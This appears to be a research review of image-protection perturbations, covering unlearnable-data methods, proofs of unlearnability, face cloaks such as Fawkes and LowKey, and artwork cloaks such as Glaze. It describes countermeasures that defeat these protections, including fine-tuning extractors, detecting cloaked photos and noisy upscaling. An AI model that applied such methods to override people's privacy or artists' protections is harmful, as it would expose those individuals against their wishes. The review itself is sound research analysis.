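BridgePure depends on access to the protection tool. Anyone can run a public app on any picture, so Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that such services verify who owns the pictures. A protector who computes the noise privately and never releases the program is safer, unless some originals leak and the learner can match them to their protected versions.

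### Noise and tint together

Wang, Zhang and colleagues designed a protection called DUNE in May 2026 with these countermeasures in mind. It adds two perturbations to each picture. The first is adversarial noise of up to 8 levels, which pushes the picture towards the category three places further down the list. The second is a faint, uniform tint for each category, made by adding fixed amounts to the red, green and blue values. JPEG compression removes fine noise but preserves the tint, while greyscale conversion weakens the tint but leaves the noise.

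JPEG compression and greyscale conversion each worked much less well when the noise and the tint were combined. JPEG compression gave a ResNet-18 80.65% accuracy with the noise alone, but only 31.18% with both. Greyscale conversion gave 64.44% with the tint alone, but only 11.85% with both. Of the seven existing countermeasures that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, the most successful was a diffusion purifier called ECLIPSE, at 57.49%. Adversarial training reached 24.96%.

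The comparison with older protections is not quite even, because the tint is added on top of the usual budget of 8 levels and is limited by measures of visual similarity instead. Larger changes strengthen any protection. When Qin and colleagues doubled the budget of error-minimizing noise, the accuracy that JPEG compression restored fell from 80.72% to 55.96%. Some of DUNE's resistance may likewise come from the size of its changes.

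Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested learners who knew how DUNE worked. Adding random tints and noise to the protected pictures left accuracy below 30%. Normalizing each colour channel separately in every picture, which cancels a uniform tint, and then applying JPEG compression raised it to 67.97%. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, strong augmentation, which requires no special knowledge of DUNE, raised accuracy to 49.22%, almost as high as the 50 to 53% it reached against four older protections.

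### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these experiments trained networks from random weights, whereas most developers fine-tune a model that has already learned from other data. Li and colleagues showed that fine-tuning weakens the protection even when the developer does nothing else to counter it. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, which reached 84.10% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10. With error-minimizing noise added to the training data, it reached 61.82%, compared with 16.42% for a network trained from scratch. With robust error-minimizing noise, the figures were 74.46% and 15.18%.

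A pretrained network already has features that respond to things like ears and wheels, so it can easily use the content of the picture to predict the label from the first training step. The noise no longer has the advantage of being easier to learn early in training. Li and colleagues checked this by replacing the pretrained layers with random ones in stages. Accuracy on protected data fell as they replaced more layers.

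Computing the noise with a pretrained surrogate was not enough to restore the protection. It lowered accuracy on robust error-minimizing noise from 74.46% to 56.08%, but on plain error-minimizing noise only from 61.82% to 59.84%. Li and colleagues' own reply, BAIT, trains the noise to overrule the content. It alternates between two steps:

1. A pretrained surrogate learns to give pictures their correct labels while each carries the noise of its own category.
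2. The noise changes so that a picture of one category carrying another category's noise gets the other category's label. A cat with dog noise should count as a dog.

The wrong categories start with those the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one and end with the least similar. The pretrained ResNet-18 reached only 14.40% accuracy after fine-tuning on BAIT data. It reached 24.22% on a subset of ImageNet after pretraining on other ImageNet categories.

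BAIT has been tested against fewer countermeasures than DUNE. In Li and colleagues' main tests, three standard augmentations left accuracy at 21% or lower, and so did JPEG compression down to quality 30. Accuracy was 27.48% at quality 20 but rose to 68.08% at quality 10, not far below the 73.95% for unprotected pictures compressed in the same way. Li and colleagues object that such compression visibly damages the pictures, but that matters little to someone who only wants a working classifier. BAIT's noise is also the same for all pictures in a category, so averaging those pictures might reveal it.

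### When only part of a dataset is protected

Existing methods assume that the protector can alter every training picture, as *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) points out, and a few clean ones are enough to undermine their protection. In *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* (2024), three kinds of noise covered 95% of CIFAR-10's training pictures, leaving 2,500 clean. Passive learners reached 75.6% to 84.2% accuracy, and 87.6% to 91.2% when 80% of the pictures were protected.

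Partial protection therefore can't ruin a dataset, but it might still stop a network from learning anything from the protected pictures, which is what an individual owner wants. Fu and colleagues tested this by protecting 80% of CIFAR-10 with robust error-minimizing noise. They compared networks adversarially trained on all the pictures with networks adversarially trained on only the clean ones.

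| Learner's radius | Clean 20% only | Clean 20% plus protected 80% | All pictures, none protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 83.37% | 82.98% | 92.37% |
| 4 levels | 79.41% | 88.09% | 89.51% |

The protected pictures did not help the learner at a radius of 2, but at a radius of 4 they added 8.7 of the 10.1 points they would have added without protection. The same noise would have protected the same owners fully or barely at all, depending on a setting that the learner chose.

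### Protections that still cost a learner accuracy

On CIFAR-10, most protections from 2022 or earlier now reduce an adaptive learner's accuracy only slightly. In APBench, the best result against each protection is below the accuracy on unaltered data by 0.7 points for error-minimizing noise, 1.5 for linearly separable blocks, 1.9 for robust noise, 4.2 for autoregressive noise and 6.6 for adversarial poisons. With 4,000 leaked pairs, the loss is at most about one point for any of the nine protections that Wang, Lu and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10.

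Learning is harder to restore on larger pictures. On a 100-category subset of ImageNet, Qin and colleagues' best countermeasure reached 42.14% accuracy against robust error-minimizing noise, 30 points below the 72.44% for unaltered data. A larger adversarial radius or leaked pairs might narrow that gap, as they did on CIFAR-10. The gap is much smaller for plain error-minimizing noise at this scale. Fu and colleagues recovered 74.88% accuracy with an adversarial radius of 1 level, about 6 points below ordinary training on unaltered pictures.

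On CIFAR-10, CUDA, BAIT and DUNE still reduce accuracy the most, even after countermeasures. The best countermeasure to CUDA in Wang, Zhang and colleagues' tests was COIN, which applies random transformations designed to counter CUDA's blur. It restored accuracy to 72.02%, about 22 points below the usual 94%. BAIT lowers the accuracy of a fine-tuned, pretrained ResNet-18 by about 16 points, about 10 of which come from the compression needed to remove it. DUNE lowers accuracy by about 26 points.

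The figures for BAIT and DUNE come from tests in which the methods' own inventors chose and ran the countermeasures. Wang, Lu and colleagues' experiments with leaked pairs did not include CUDA and predate BAIT and DUNE. Dang and colleagues tested none of the three methods in October 2026.

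## Can unlearnability be proved?

Experiments only show how a protection fares against the learners someone has tried, whereas a proof could also cover learners that nobody has invented yet. If someone proved that no network trained on a set of protected pictures could exceed 15% clean test accuracy, the protector would not have to guess what countermeasures people will use in five years. Two groups have attempted such proofs, and the value of each depends on which learners it covers.

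### A bound around one trained network

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, define true learnability as the highest clean test accuracy that any network trained on the protected data could reach. They can't compute it, because nobody can list all the networks a learner might end up with. A useful bound has to cover a smaller set than every possible setting of the weights, because one of those settings is the network someone would get by training on unaltered pictures.

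They build theirs around a surrogate, a ResNet-18 trained on the protected pictures. Its weights may shift by a total distance of up to η, and each weight then receives random noise of typical size σ. The certified (q, η)-learnability is an accuracy that a network drawn at random in this way stays at or below with probability at least q, whatever the direction of the shift. The main experiments use a q of 0.9. The computation has four steps:

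1. Train the surrogate on the protected pictures.
2. Make 1,000 copies and add random noise to all the weights of each copy.
3. Measure the copies' accuracy on clean test pictures and rank them from worst to best.
4. Read off the accuracy at the rank given by Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ), with a small upward correction because there are only 1,000 copies.

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above the mean. The formula works because shifting a normal distribution by a distance η changes the probability of any outcome by only a limited amount, so using a higher rank makes up for the shift. With q at 0.9, η at 1 and σ at 0.8, the sum in brackets is 1.28 + 1.25 = 2.53, which gives a rank of 99.4%. After the correction, the bound is the second-highest accuracy among the 1,000 copies.

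Wang, Xue and colleagues also designed noise to lower this bound. It is class-wise error-minimizing noise with the usual budget of 8 levels on CIFAR-10, but they compute it to keep the loss low for both the surrogate and randomly disturbed copies of it. With the settings above, the published bound for CIFAR-10 is 13.72%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. That figure includes an adjustment for comparing surrogates with different starting accuracies, and without it the bound is about 14.4%.

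### Which networks the bound covers

The bound applies to random draws, which are a poor model of training. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so adding noise of size 0.8 to each one moves the network a distance of about 0.8 × √11,000,000, or 2,650, compared with a permitted shift of 1. A random change this large will hardly ever improve the network, whereas training moves the weights in directions that reduce the loss.

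A low bound can hold even when much more accurate networks are close by. In an experiment with plain error-minimizing noise, the method gave a bound of about 14% at a distance of 1 for a surrogate trained in the ordinary way, again without the adjustment. Wang, Xue and colleagues then fine-tuned that surrogate on a fifth of the clean training pictures, and its accuracy rose to nearly 60% within a distance of 2.

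Their own noise did better in the same test, but only around a surrogate they had specially trained to tolerate disturbed weights. Fine-tuning raised that surrogate's accuracy from 10.68% to 12.98%. When they instead trained a network on the same kind of protected data in the ordinary way, as a learner would, fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 11.62% to 72.37%. The bound for the special surrogate therefore can't simply be applied to the networks that learners produce. The 72.37% doesn't mean that the protected pictures were useful to the learner, since Huang and colleagues' network reached 84.3% from a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 alone.

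Wang, Xue and colleagues argue that unlearnability can be proved, at least for standard training. They trained ten ResNet-18s on their protected data from different random starting points and found that corresponding weights differed with a standard deviation of only 0.01, well within the range of the random noise they add to the weights. But across all the weights, differences of that size put two networks about 33 apart, while even their smaller noise setting, 0.25 per weight, produces draws about 830 from the original network. Draws as close as 33 are extremely rare, and because the bound allows one draw in ten to exceed it, all of them could do so.

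Strictly speaking, the proof doesn't cover even a passive learner, because its weights come from training and not from a random draw. It also doesn't cover learners who use adversarial training, clean the pictures before training or add clean data, unless their final weights happen to behave like typical draws. A network with a different design has different weights and needs its own certificate. Most learners start from a pretrained network, and their weights may also end up far from the surrogate's.

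The evidence for these learners is experimental. The table gives the clean test accuracy (%) that Wang, Xue and colleagues measured for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Their noise | Plain error-minimizing noise | Unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.62 | 11.89 | 94.90 |
| CutOut (hides part of each picture) | 12.05 | 14.42 | 95.18 |
| MixUp (blends pairs of pictures) | 24.66 | 17.79 | 95.21 |
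| Fast AutoAugment (automatically chosen distortions) | 35.33 | 22.71 | 95.14 |
| Adversarial training | 85.03 | 85.06 | 84.97 |

Adversarial training removed the protection completely. The noise designed for provable protection did worse against two of the three kinds of augmentation than the plain noise it was meant to improve on.

CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the method, described the work much more confidently to the public. Its news release, *New research could block AI learning from your online content* (2025), describes a mathematical guarantee that holds "even against adaptive attacks or retraining attempts". The results in the table contradict this for adversarial training. Wang, Xue and colleagues were more careful in their conference slides (2025), where they limited the guarantee to classifiers "under some constraints" and listed wider coverage as future work.

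### Raising the Bayes error

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the learner's weights at all. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which knows the probability of every label for every picture and always chooses the most likely one:

Bayes error = 1 − the average over all pictures x of [ the largest p(c | x) over all labels c ]

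Suppose cats and dogs are equally common and a learner has a single measurement of how pointed their ears are. Cats average +1 and dogs −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier calls everything above zero a cat, and its error rate is called the Bayes error. *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality* (Theisen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the Bayes error for two classes like these as 1 − Φ(d/2), where *d* is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. Here *d* is 2, so the Bayes error is 15.9%. If a protector lowers every cat's measurement by 0.5 and raises every dog's by 0.5, *d* falls to 1 and the Bayes error rises to 30.9%.

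Nobody knows the true label probabilities for real photos, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimate them from similar pictures. For each picture, they tally the labels of all the others, giving closer ones more weight. They measure closeness by the features that a ResNet-18 computes, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what two photos show. The estimated Bayes error is one minus the top label's share of the total weight, averaged over all pictures. They then change the pixels step by step, within the usual 8 levels, to raise this estimate. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 5.65% to 24.53%.

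They prove that, with small enough steps, the estimate for the protected pictures can't end up below the estimate for the originals. The proof doesn't guarantee an increase of any particular size, and it concerns the features of only one network. *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (2019) proves that processing data can never lower its Bayes error, though it may raise it. Features are processed pixels, so a learner who works from the pixels, or from another network's features, may face a much lower Bayes error than 24.53%.

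A larger problem is that the Bayes error of the protected pictures limits accuracy on those pictures, while the goal of training is accuracy on ordinary ones. In the example with the ears, the protection nearly doubled the Bayes error, but a learner trained on the altered measurements still puts the boundary at zero. It makes 15.9% errors on unaltered animals, the same as without the protection. Conversely, the plus-and-minus pattern in the earlier cat-and-dog example made the protected labels almost perfectly predictable, so the Bayes error was near zero, yet the trained model was barely better than guessing on ordinary pictures.

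The perturbation does lower clean accuracy in practice, even if the theorem doesn't explain why. A ResNet-18 reached 28.12% after training on fully protected CIFAR-10, compared with about 95% for the originals. More unusually, training with half the pictures protected gave 69.68%, well below the 91.16% from training on the clean half alone. Huang and colleagues' noise gave 92.51% in the same test, so those protected pictures helped the learner slightly. A learner who could recognise pictures protected by Zhang, Sun and colleagues' method would do better to discard them, which is what the pictures' owners want.

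Adversarial training still reached 74.5% accuracy, about 20.6 points below ordinary training on the originals. Zhang, Sun and colleagues consider the resulting model largely unusable. Much of the gap may come from adversarial training itself, which reached only 84.97% on unaltered pictures in Wang, Xue and colleagues' tests. Measured against that figure, the perturbation lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

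### Why encryption can offer a guarantee

Encryption provides an assurance that these methods lack. Under standard assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard, no feasible computation, including any that nobody has thought of yet, can reveal anything about the content of a well-encrypted photo without the key, apart from details such as its size. Encryption also hides the photo from people, so friends without the key see only meaningless data.

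Someone who posts a portrait publicly wants strangers to see it, and the learner downloads the same file they do, so the strangers have no key that the learner lacks. The protection has to rely on differences in how people and models process the file, and the learner can change how its model does this. Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest giving authorized users the noise so that they can subtract it and train normally. The noise then works a little like a key, but everyone else can still see what is in the picture.

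In *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) studied the opposite problem, which is how to alter data so that models can learn from it while the originals stay secret. They proved that no such alteration can hide data as well as cryptography does if the data stays useful for training. Someone who sees the altered data can always do slightly better than chance at telling which of two datasets it came from, even when the two differ in a single example. Replacing every picture with the same constant would hide everything, but models couldn't learn from the result. The theorem doesn't apply directly to protective perturbations, which aren't meant to keep pictures secret, but it does show that data can lose the full protection of encryption by being useful for even one purpose.

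### Could any guarantee cover readable pictures?

For small perturbations, there is a proof on the learner's side. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, showed that for any perturbation within a budget ε:

loss on the original pictures ≤ adversarial loss on the protected pictures, with radius ε

Adversarial training reduces the adversarial loss, and the bound holds because, as with robust noise, a change within that radius can restore the original picture. A classifier as hard to fool as a person would have a low adversarial loss on protected pictures, because changes of 8 levels by the protector and 8 more by the learner would rarely make a person mistake a cat for a dog. No protection within the budget can prevent such a classifier from existing. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find one, and a learner with too few pictures or too little computing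 power may fail.

Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, conclude that a perturbation can't be both imperceptible and protective. Their theorem shows that larger perturbations take more random noise to remove. But it applies only to AVATAR, their own purifier, and assumes that the learner has a diffusion model for the relevant kind of image, so it doesn't establish that every invisible protection fails.

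Guarantees for restricted learners remain possible. For example, someone protecting data could try to prove a bound for one network design with a fixed training procedure and no clean data. But they could also train that network and measure the result, so the proof would add little unless it covered many more learners than they could test. The proof would also have to specify the task, because even a perfect bound on classification accuracy would not rule out the other uses that *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* tested.

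## Did cloaked photos keep people out of facial recognition?

Fawkes (July 2020) and LowKey (January 2021) are free tools for cloaking photos before posting them. Each made some facial recognition systems fail when it was released. Within about a year, researchers had shown that newer systems could recognise most people who used the tools, and that a company with access to the tools could overcome the cloaking without waiting for a newer system.

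### How a cloak changes the match

Suppose a facial recognition system compared photos using only two numbers for each, so that every photo was a point on a map, and a street camera's picture of a woman landed at (0, 0). Her ordinary portraits would lie around (1, 0), and the system would find them first. If the system had only her cloaked portraits, they would lie around (6, 8), 10 units away. The nearest photo of anyone else would be at (3, 0), so the system would return that person's name.

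To move the portraits towards a dissimilar person, the target, Fawkes alters each photo *x* to solve this problem:

minimize over x′: the distance between Φ(x′) and Φ(t), with DSSIM(x, x′) at most 0.007

Φ is the surrogate feature extractor, *t* is a photo of the target and x′ is the cloaked photo. DSSIM is Fawkes's estimate of visible difference, which is zero for identical pictures. The company's database doesn't have to include the target, because the user's stored photos only need to be far from her real face. The system may then name someone with no connection to her. *Reclaiming Data Agency in the Age of Ubiquitous Machine Learning* (Wenger, 2023), a dissertation by one of Fawkes's developers, warned that police could arrest that person by mistake.

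*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) alters each photo so that the list of numbers a recognition model computes from it moves as far as possible from the original list, without aiming for a particular target. It sets no fixed limit on the perturbation, but subtracts a penalty for visible changes from the distance it maximizes. To improve transfer to other models, it averages that distance over four surrogate models and over blurred and unblurred copies of the photo. It also accounts for how real systems find, straighten and crop the face before computing the list.

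### The first tests on commercial services

In 2020, Shan and colleagues reported that cloaking photos gave at least 95% protection regardless of how the facial recognition model was trained, and 100% against Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and Face++. Cherepanova and colleagues objected that the database in the commercial tests held only 50 photos. They also argued that preventing a correct first guess isn't enough, since police often work through a list of suspects.

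For their own tests, they used FaceScrub, a collection of photos of 530 celebrities, and cloaked the stored photos of 100 of those celebrities. They also added a million photos of other people to the Rekognition database. The table shows how often each service recognised the 100 celebrities in new, unaltered photos.

| Stored photos | Rekognition, closest match | Rekognition, among the 50 closest | Azure Face, closest match |
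|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Cloaked with Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Cloaked with LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

Fawkes barely reduced how often the right person appeared among 50 candidates. LowKey almost always kept the right person off that list, but it worked less well on full-size photos. In a smaller test with ten people, Rekognition included the right person among its 50 candidates for 32.5% of new photos, even at LowKey's strongest setting, though Azure recognised none.

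LowKey's changes were also visible, mostly as spots and altered skin texture. When Cherepanova and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty for visible changes from 0.05 to 0.08, the rate at which Rekognition included the right person among 50 candidates rose from 2.4% to 17.2%. They suggested making the changes more attractive so that more people would use them. *AuraMask* (2026) takes this approach, using decorative filters that take 1 to 3 seconds to apply.

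The Azure result contradicted the Fawkes team's findings. Wenger says that the LowKey researchers contacted the team about six months after Fawkes came out, and that new experiments confirmed the drop in protection. Janssen and Carton (2021), two security students, also found that none of Fawkes's protection levels worked on Azure. The Fawkes team concluded that Microsoft had trained its model on photos cloaked with the public Fawkes code. Cloaks the team computed with a private extractor still worked.

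The evidence that training by Microsoft explains Fawkes's poor results is indirect. In the LowKey tests, Fawkes did about as badly on Amazon's Rekognition as on Microsoft's service, which training by Microsoft can't explain. Its cloaks may have transferred poorly to both services, and the private extractor may have been a better surrogate.

### Training on cloaked faces

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did openly what the Fawkes team suspected Microsoft of doing. They also used FaceScrub, protecting one person at a time. They cloaked 70% of that person's photos and stored them with unaltered photos of the other 529 people. They left the person's remaining photos unaltered and tried to identify the person in each one by finding the closest stored photo. They repeated this for 20 people and averaged the results.

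The error rates of 55 to 77% for protected people, against 8% for others, were measured with an ordinary extractor called WebFace. This was an easy test for the first version of Fawkes because it also used WebFace as its surrogate.

Fine-tuning the extractor for 500 steps brought the error rate for protected people down to everyone else's. The fine-tuning used photos of 265 people, many of them also in cloaked versions. None of the protected people were among the 265, so the extractor had learned to ignore cloaks in general. It also resisted cloaks in a second collection of photos of 150 celebrities.

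Wenger defends cloaks partly because they raise the cost of recognising people, but concedes that she has no estimate of that cost. Judging by these experiments, it is small. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used LowKey on about 14,000 photos, which would take one graphics card about five days at the 32 seconds per photo that Cherepanova and colleagues measured. Fine-tuning for 500 steps of 32 photos each is a minor job for a company that collects billions of photos. The company also has to do this work only once per tool, however many people use it.

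An extractor that resists cloaks may be slightly less accurate on ordinary photos, but a company can pair it with a more accurate one and use it only when the accurate one finds no close match. This is what usually happens with a protected person, because cloaked photos usually end up far from every real face. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set up such a system so that fewer than 2% of ordinary photos needed both extractors. It matched the accuracy of the better extractor and still recognised protected people.

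They also trained a detector for cloaked photos on pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, it flagged 99.8% of the cloaked photos, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were cloaked. A company could use such a detector to discard cloaked photos of anyone who also has ordinary ones online. Police could use it to single out people who had tried to avoid recognition.

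### Waiting for a better extractor

A passive learner can also get past a cloak by replacing its extractor from time to time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested seven extractors whose training did not involve cloaks. The original Fawkes substantially raised the error rate of only one, WebFace, which was the surrogate model Fawkes used to generate its cloaks.

The Fawkes team released version 1.0 in April 2021. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), it switched to ArcFace extractors, which were newer, and added randomness to the choice of model. The new cloaks caused a 100% error rate on Fawkes's own surrogate extractor and also worked against several other established extractors. But they failed against MagFace, an extractor released a month before the update.

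LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions and released in the same month as LowKey. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on faces, which made it more accurate but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. They then averaged the weights of the two versions, 60% fine-tuned and 40% original. The combined model was 92% accurate on ordinary photos. LowKey doubled its error rate, but the model still recognised LowKey users in 84% of photos. The researchers knew of no real facial recognition system based on CLIP, and theirs was less accurate than MagFace, which reached 96.6%.

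People who had cloaked their photos with the old version of Fawkes could not regain protection by switching to the new one. When half of a person's stored photos had old cloaks and half had new ones, the error rate on the new version's own surrogate model was 6%, compared with 100% when all had new cloaks. The old cloaks did not work against that model, so the system matched new pictures to the photos with old cloaks.

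A mask worn in public avoids this problem. Florian Tramèr, who worked on these experiments, told the student newspaper The Chicago Maroon that someone who expects facial recognition at an airport can bring a better mask every year.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that using tidy photo collections and protecting only one person may have made recognition easier than in practice. But other conditions favoured the cloaks. The researchers counted recognition as successful only if the closest match was correct, and they used faces that were already cropped and aligned, so the cloaks didn't have to survive an unknown system's preparation of the photos.

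### One uncloaked photo

A single uncloaked portrait can undo the protection of all the cloaked ones. If the woman in the earlier example has an uncloaked portrait at (1, 0), it is closer to the street camera's picture than the stranger's photo at (3, 0), so the system returns her name no matter how many cloaked portraits she has at (6, 8). Radiya-Dixit and colleagues confirmed that one uncloaked photo greatly weakened the protection from existing tools.

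Shan and colleagues had been more optimistic, reporting that Fawkes could still protect people more than 80% of the time when the learner had some uncloaked photos. One remedy they proposed was a decoy account with photos altered so that an extractor places them near the user's real face. New pictures of the user may then match the decoy, but they may also match any ordinary photo that friends, employers or newspapers have posted. By 2023, Wenger agreed that modern systems need only one clean picture. She cited a case where Clearview AI identified a person from a photo that showed them faintly in a mirror.

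Most adults already had photos online before Fawkes existed. Because people remain recognisable for many years, a company could ignore photos posted since 2020 and match new pictures against older ones, so even a perfect cloak would not protect these adults. It could still help someone with no earlier photos online, such as a young child, but only if nobody ever posted an uncloaked one. Wenger suggests that social media platforms could cloak photos, since they can alter pictures of a person no matter who posts them, and could also limit scraping more strictly.

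### What the Fawkes team expected

Ben Zhao, another of Fawkes's developers, anticipated some of these difficulties. In 2020 he told UChicago CS, his university's computer science department, that people might find short-term countermeasures but that tools like Fawkes would keep a significant role in the long run. Wenger was more cautious three years later. She wrote that such tools do not guarantee lasting protection and "were never meant to be permanent solutions". They were meant to help until better technology or regulation arrived.

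A company can keep the cloaked photos in the meantime, though. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded no changes to the code of Fawkes, the cloaking tool, for more than a year after 2 August 2023.

Some public advice still relies on the early results. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* repeats the developers' claim of 100% effectiveness, although it also discusses drawbacks. It tells readers that a system won't recognise them when it compares their cloaked images with photos it may already have. But a system that already has ordinary photos of someone can match those photos to a new picture from a camera, even if that person cloaks later photos.

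### Tests on current systems

An experiment from February 2026 suggests that Fawkes leaves much of a face's identity intact. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* used a diffusion model to rebuild faces from the embeddings (lists of numbers) that a recognition model produced for photos cloaked at Fawkes's medium setting. A different recognition model, MobileFace, often matched the rebuilt faces to the original people.

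Papers on newer cloaks report much better results. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) reports a 97.9% protection rate against one recognition model. It compares its method with 11 others using figures from their original papers, which is risky because evaluation methods differ. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) found that two papers' results for the same method, on the same photos and with the same nominal thresholds, differed by up to 23.7 percentage points.

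Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen protections from 2021 to 2026 had been evaluated. For the protections published after 2021, none of the evaluations whose code they could read aligned the faces first. These tests shrank the whole photo, or a box around the face, and gave the result to the recognition model. Real systems locate the eyes, nose and mouth, then rotate, scale and crop the face to a standard position. This changes which pixels the model combines and can cancel a perturbation computed for the whole photo.

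To measure the effect, they gave recognition models the same protected photos both ways. They tested a standard perturbation of up to 16 brightness levels and one of their own, which makes larger changes where they matter most. They also recomputed both perturbations with the alignment step included. The table shows how often the models failed to match a protected photo to its unaltered original.

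| Perturbation | Four older models, whole photo | Four older models, aligned face | Three modern models, whole photo | Three modern models, aligned face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54.8% | 24.4% | 40.9% | 1.9% |
| Standard, computed with alignment | 68.2% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 47.3% |
| Their own | 92.9% | 86.0% | 75.5% | 35.1% |
| Their own, computed with alignment | 95.9% | 98.2% | 93.0% | 83.9% |

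Current systems are therefore not immune to cloaks. Parlayıcı and colleagues point out that LowKey already included alignment in 2021, but later researchers dropped it. Parlayıcı and colleagues did not retest LowKey or Fawkes, so how well either works on these modern models remains unknown.

Results on commercial services matched the aligned-face tests more closely than the whole-photo tests. On Face++, the standard perturbation protected 13.1% of photos, compared with predictions of 72% from the whole-photo test and 13% from the aligned test. On Rekognition, two perturbations predicted to protect 100% and 72% of photos protected 18% and 8%. Including alignment raised protection on Face++ by 27 and 43 points for the two perturbations. These figures describe the systems as they stood in 2026, without the training on cloaked photos that defeated Fawkes and LowKey five years earlier.

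## Did cloaks stop generators from copying artists' styles and people's voices?

Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth alter artworks to stop image generators trained on them from copying the artist's style. All three spoil many imitations when the person training the generator takes no countermeasures. In 2024, Hönig and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the pictures and then enlarging them with an AI model undoes most of that protection. Protections against voice cloning did little better in a 2025 test.

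### How a generator copies a style

A generator such as Stable Diffusion does most of its work on a compressed version of each picture. Its encoder turns the picture into a much smaller set of numbers, the latent representation, and its decoder turns such numbers back into a picture. A third part, the denoiser, learns from latent representations mixed with random noise. It receives each one with a caption and has to predict the noise:

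minimize over θ: the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z, t, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise, ε_θ is the denoiser's prediction, *z* is the noisy latent representation, *t* indicates how much noise it contains and *c* is the caption. To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, guided by the user's prompt.

An image generator can imitate Van Gogh on request because it was trained on his paintings. To copy a less famous illustrator, an imitator usually has to fine-tune the generator. They download some of the illustrator's pictures, use a captioning model to describe each one and add the illustrator's name to the caption, as in "a castle by nulevoy". They then continue training with the same loss until the denoiser associates the name with the style. According to *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023), as few as 20 pictures can be enough, and the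 training takes about 18 minutes on a low-end consumer graphics card. In one early case, a Reddit user copied the style of the American artist Hollie Mengert in a model that anyone could download.

### Misleading the encoder or the denoiser

Glaze and Mist target the encoder. Glaze first uses a style-transfer model to repaint the artwork in a different style, for example turning a charcoal portrait into an oil painting in the manner of Van Gogh. It then alters the original so that the encoder gives it nearly the same latent representation as the repainted version:

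minimize over δ: ‖E(x + δ) − E(Ω(x, T))‖², with LPIPS(x + δ, x) at most p

*E* is the encoder, *x* the artwork, *δ* the perturbation and Ω(*x*, *T*) the artwork repainted in the target style *T*. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person, and *p* is the budget, usually 0.05 in the developers' tests. A denoiser trained on these pictures learns to associate the artist's name with a style closer to Van Gogh's.

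The repainted version shows the same subject in the same position, so the optimization uses its allowed perturbation to change style. Face cloaks such as Fawkes and LowKey worked poorly on art, even when they were clearly visible. Shan and colleagues explain that these cloaks shift all of a picture's features, including the objects and their positions, and that a generator's encoder retains far more of this detail than a facial recognition model does.

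Mist moves an artwork's latent representation towards that of an unrelated image, and it can use the same image for every artwork. Anti-DreamBooth targets the denoiser instead of the encoder, making its predictions as wrong as possible. Fine-tuning would normally correct those errors, so the tool alternates between fine-tuning a surrogate model on the altered pictures and strengthening the perturbation against it. Its developers meant it to prevent fake pictures of real people, but Hönig and colleagues found that it also disrupted style imitation.

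### The Glaze developers' results in 2023

Shan and colleagues showed each participating artist four original works and four imitations, then asked how well their tool's protection had worked. With Stable Diffusion, artists rated the protection successful 93 to 94% of the time when the artworks were cloaked and 4 to 5% of the time when they were not. More than 92% of the 1,156 artists in the main survey were willing to post pictures altered this much.

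The ratings remained high when the researchers tried to defeat Glaze themselves. Glaze's success rate was still 85.3% when they compressed the cloaked pictures before fine-tuning and ran the finished imitations through an upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and adds detail. It was at least 88.7% when they adapted the method that had defeated Fawkes and LowKey, which was to train on cloaked examples.

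One proposed explanation for the difference from facial recognition is that a face recogniser has to choose one name, so a weakened cloak often doesn't change the result. A generator can produce any mixture of styles, so even a weakened cloak pulls the imitation slightly away from the artist's style, and a slightly wrong imitation may be useless.

But an imitation also counted as a success for Glaze when it looked bad for other reasons. Generators trained on noisy or heavily compressed pictures produced noisy or blurry ones, which the artists rated as failed imitations. The tests therefore did not show what would happen if an imitator could clean the pictures without damaging them.

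### Noise, then upscaling

In noisy upscaling, the imitator adds random noise to each protected picture and passes it to the Stable Diffusion Upscaler, whose developers trained it on noisy pictures. The upscaler removes the protective perturbation along with the added noise. Upscaling alone leaves most of the perturbation in place, and upscaling after JPEG compression magnifies the compression's defects. It also matters that noisy upscaling cleans the pictures before training, whereas the Glaze developers had upscaled the imitations afterwards.

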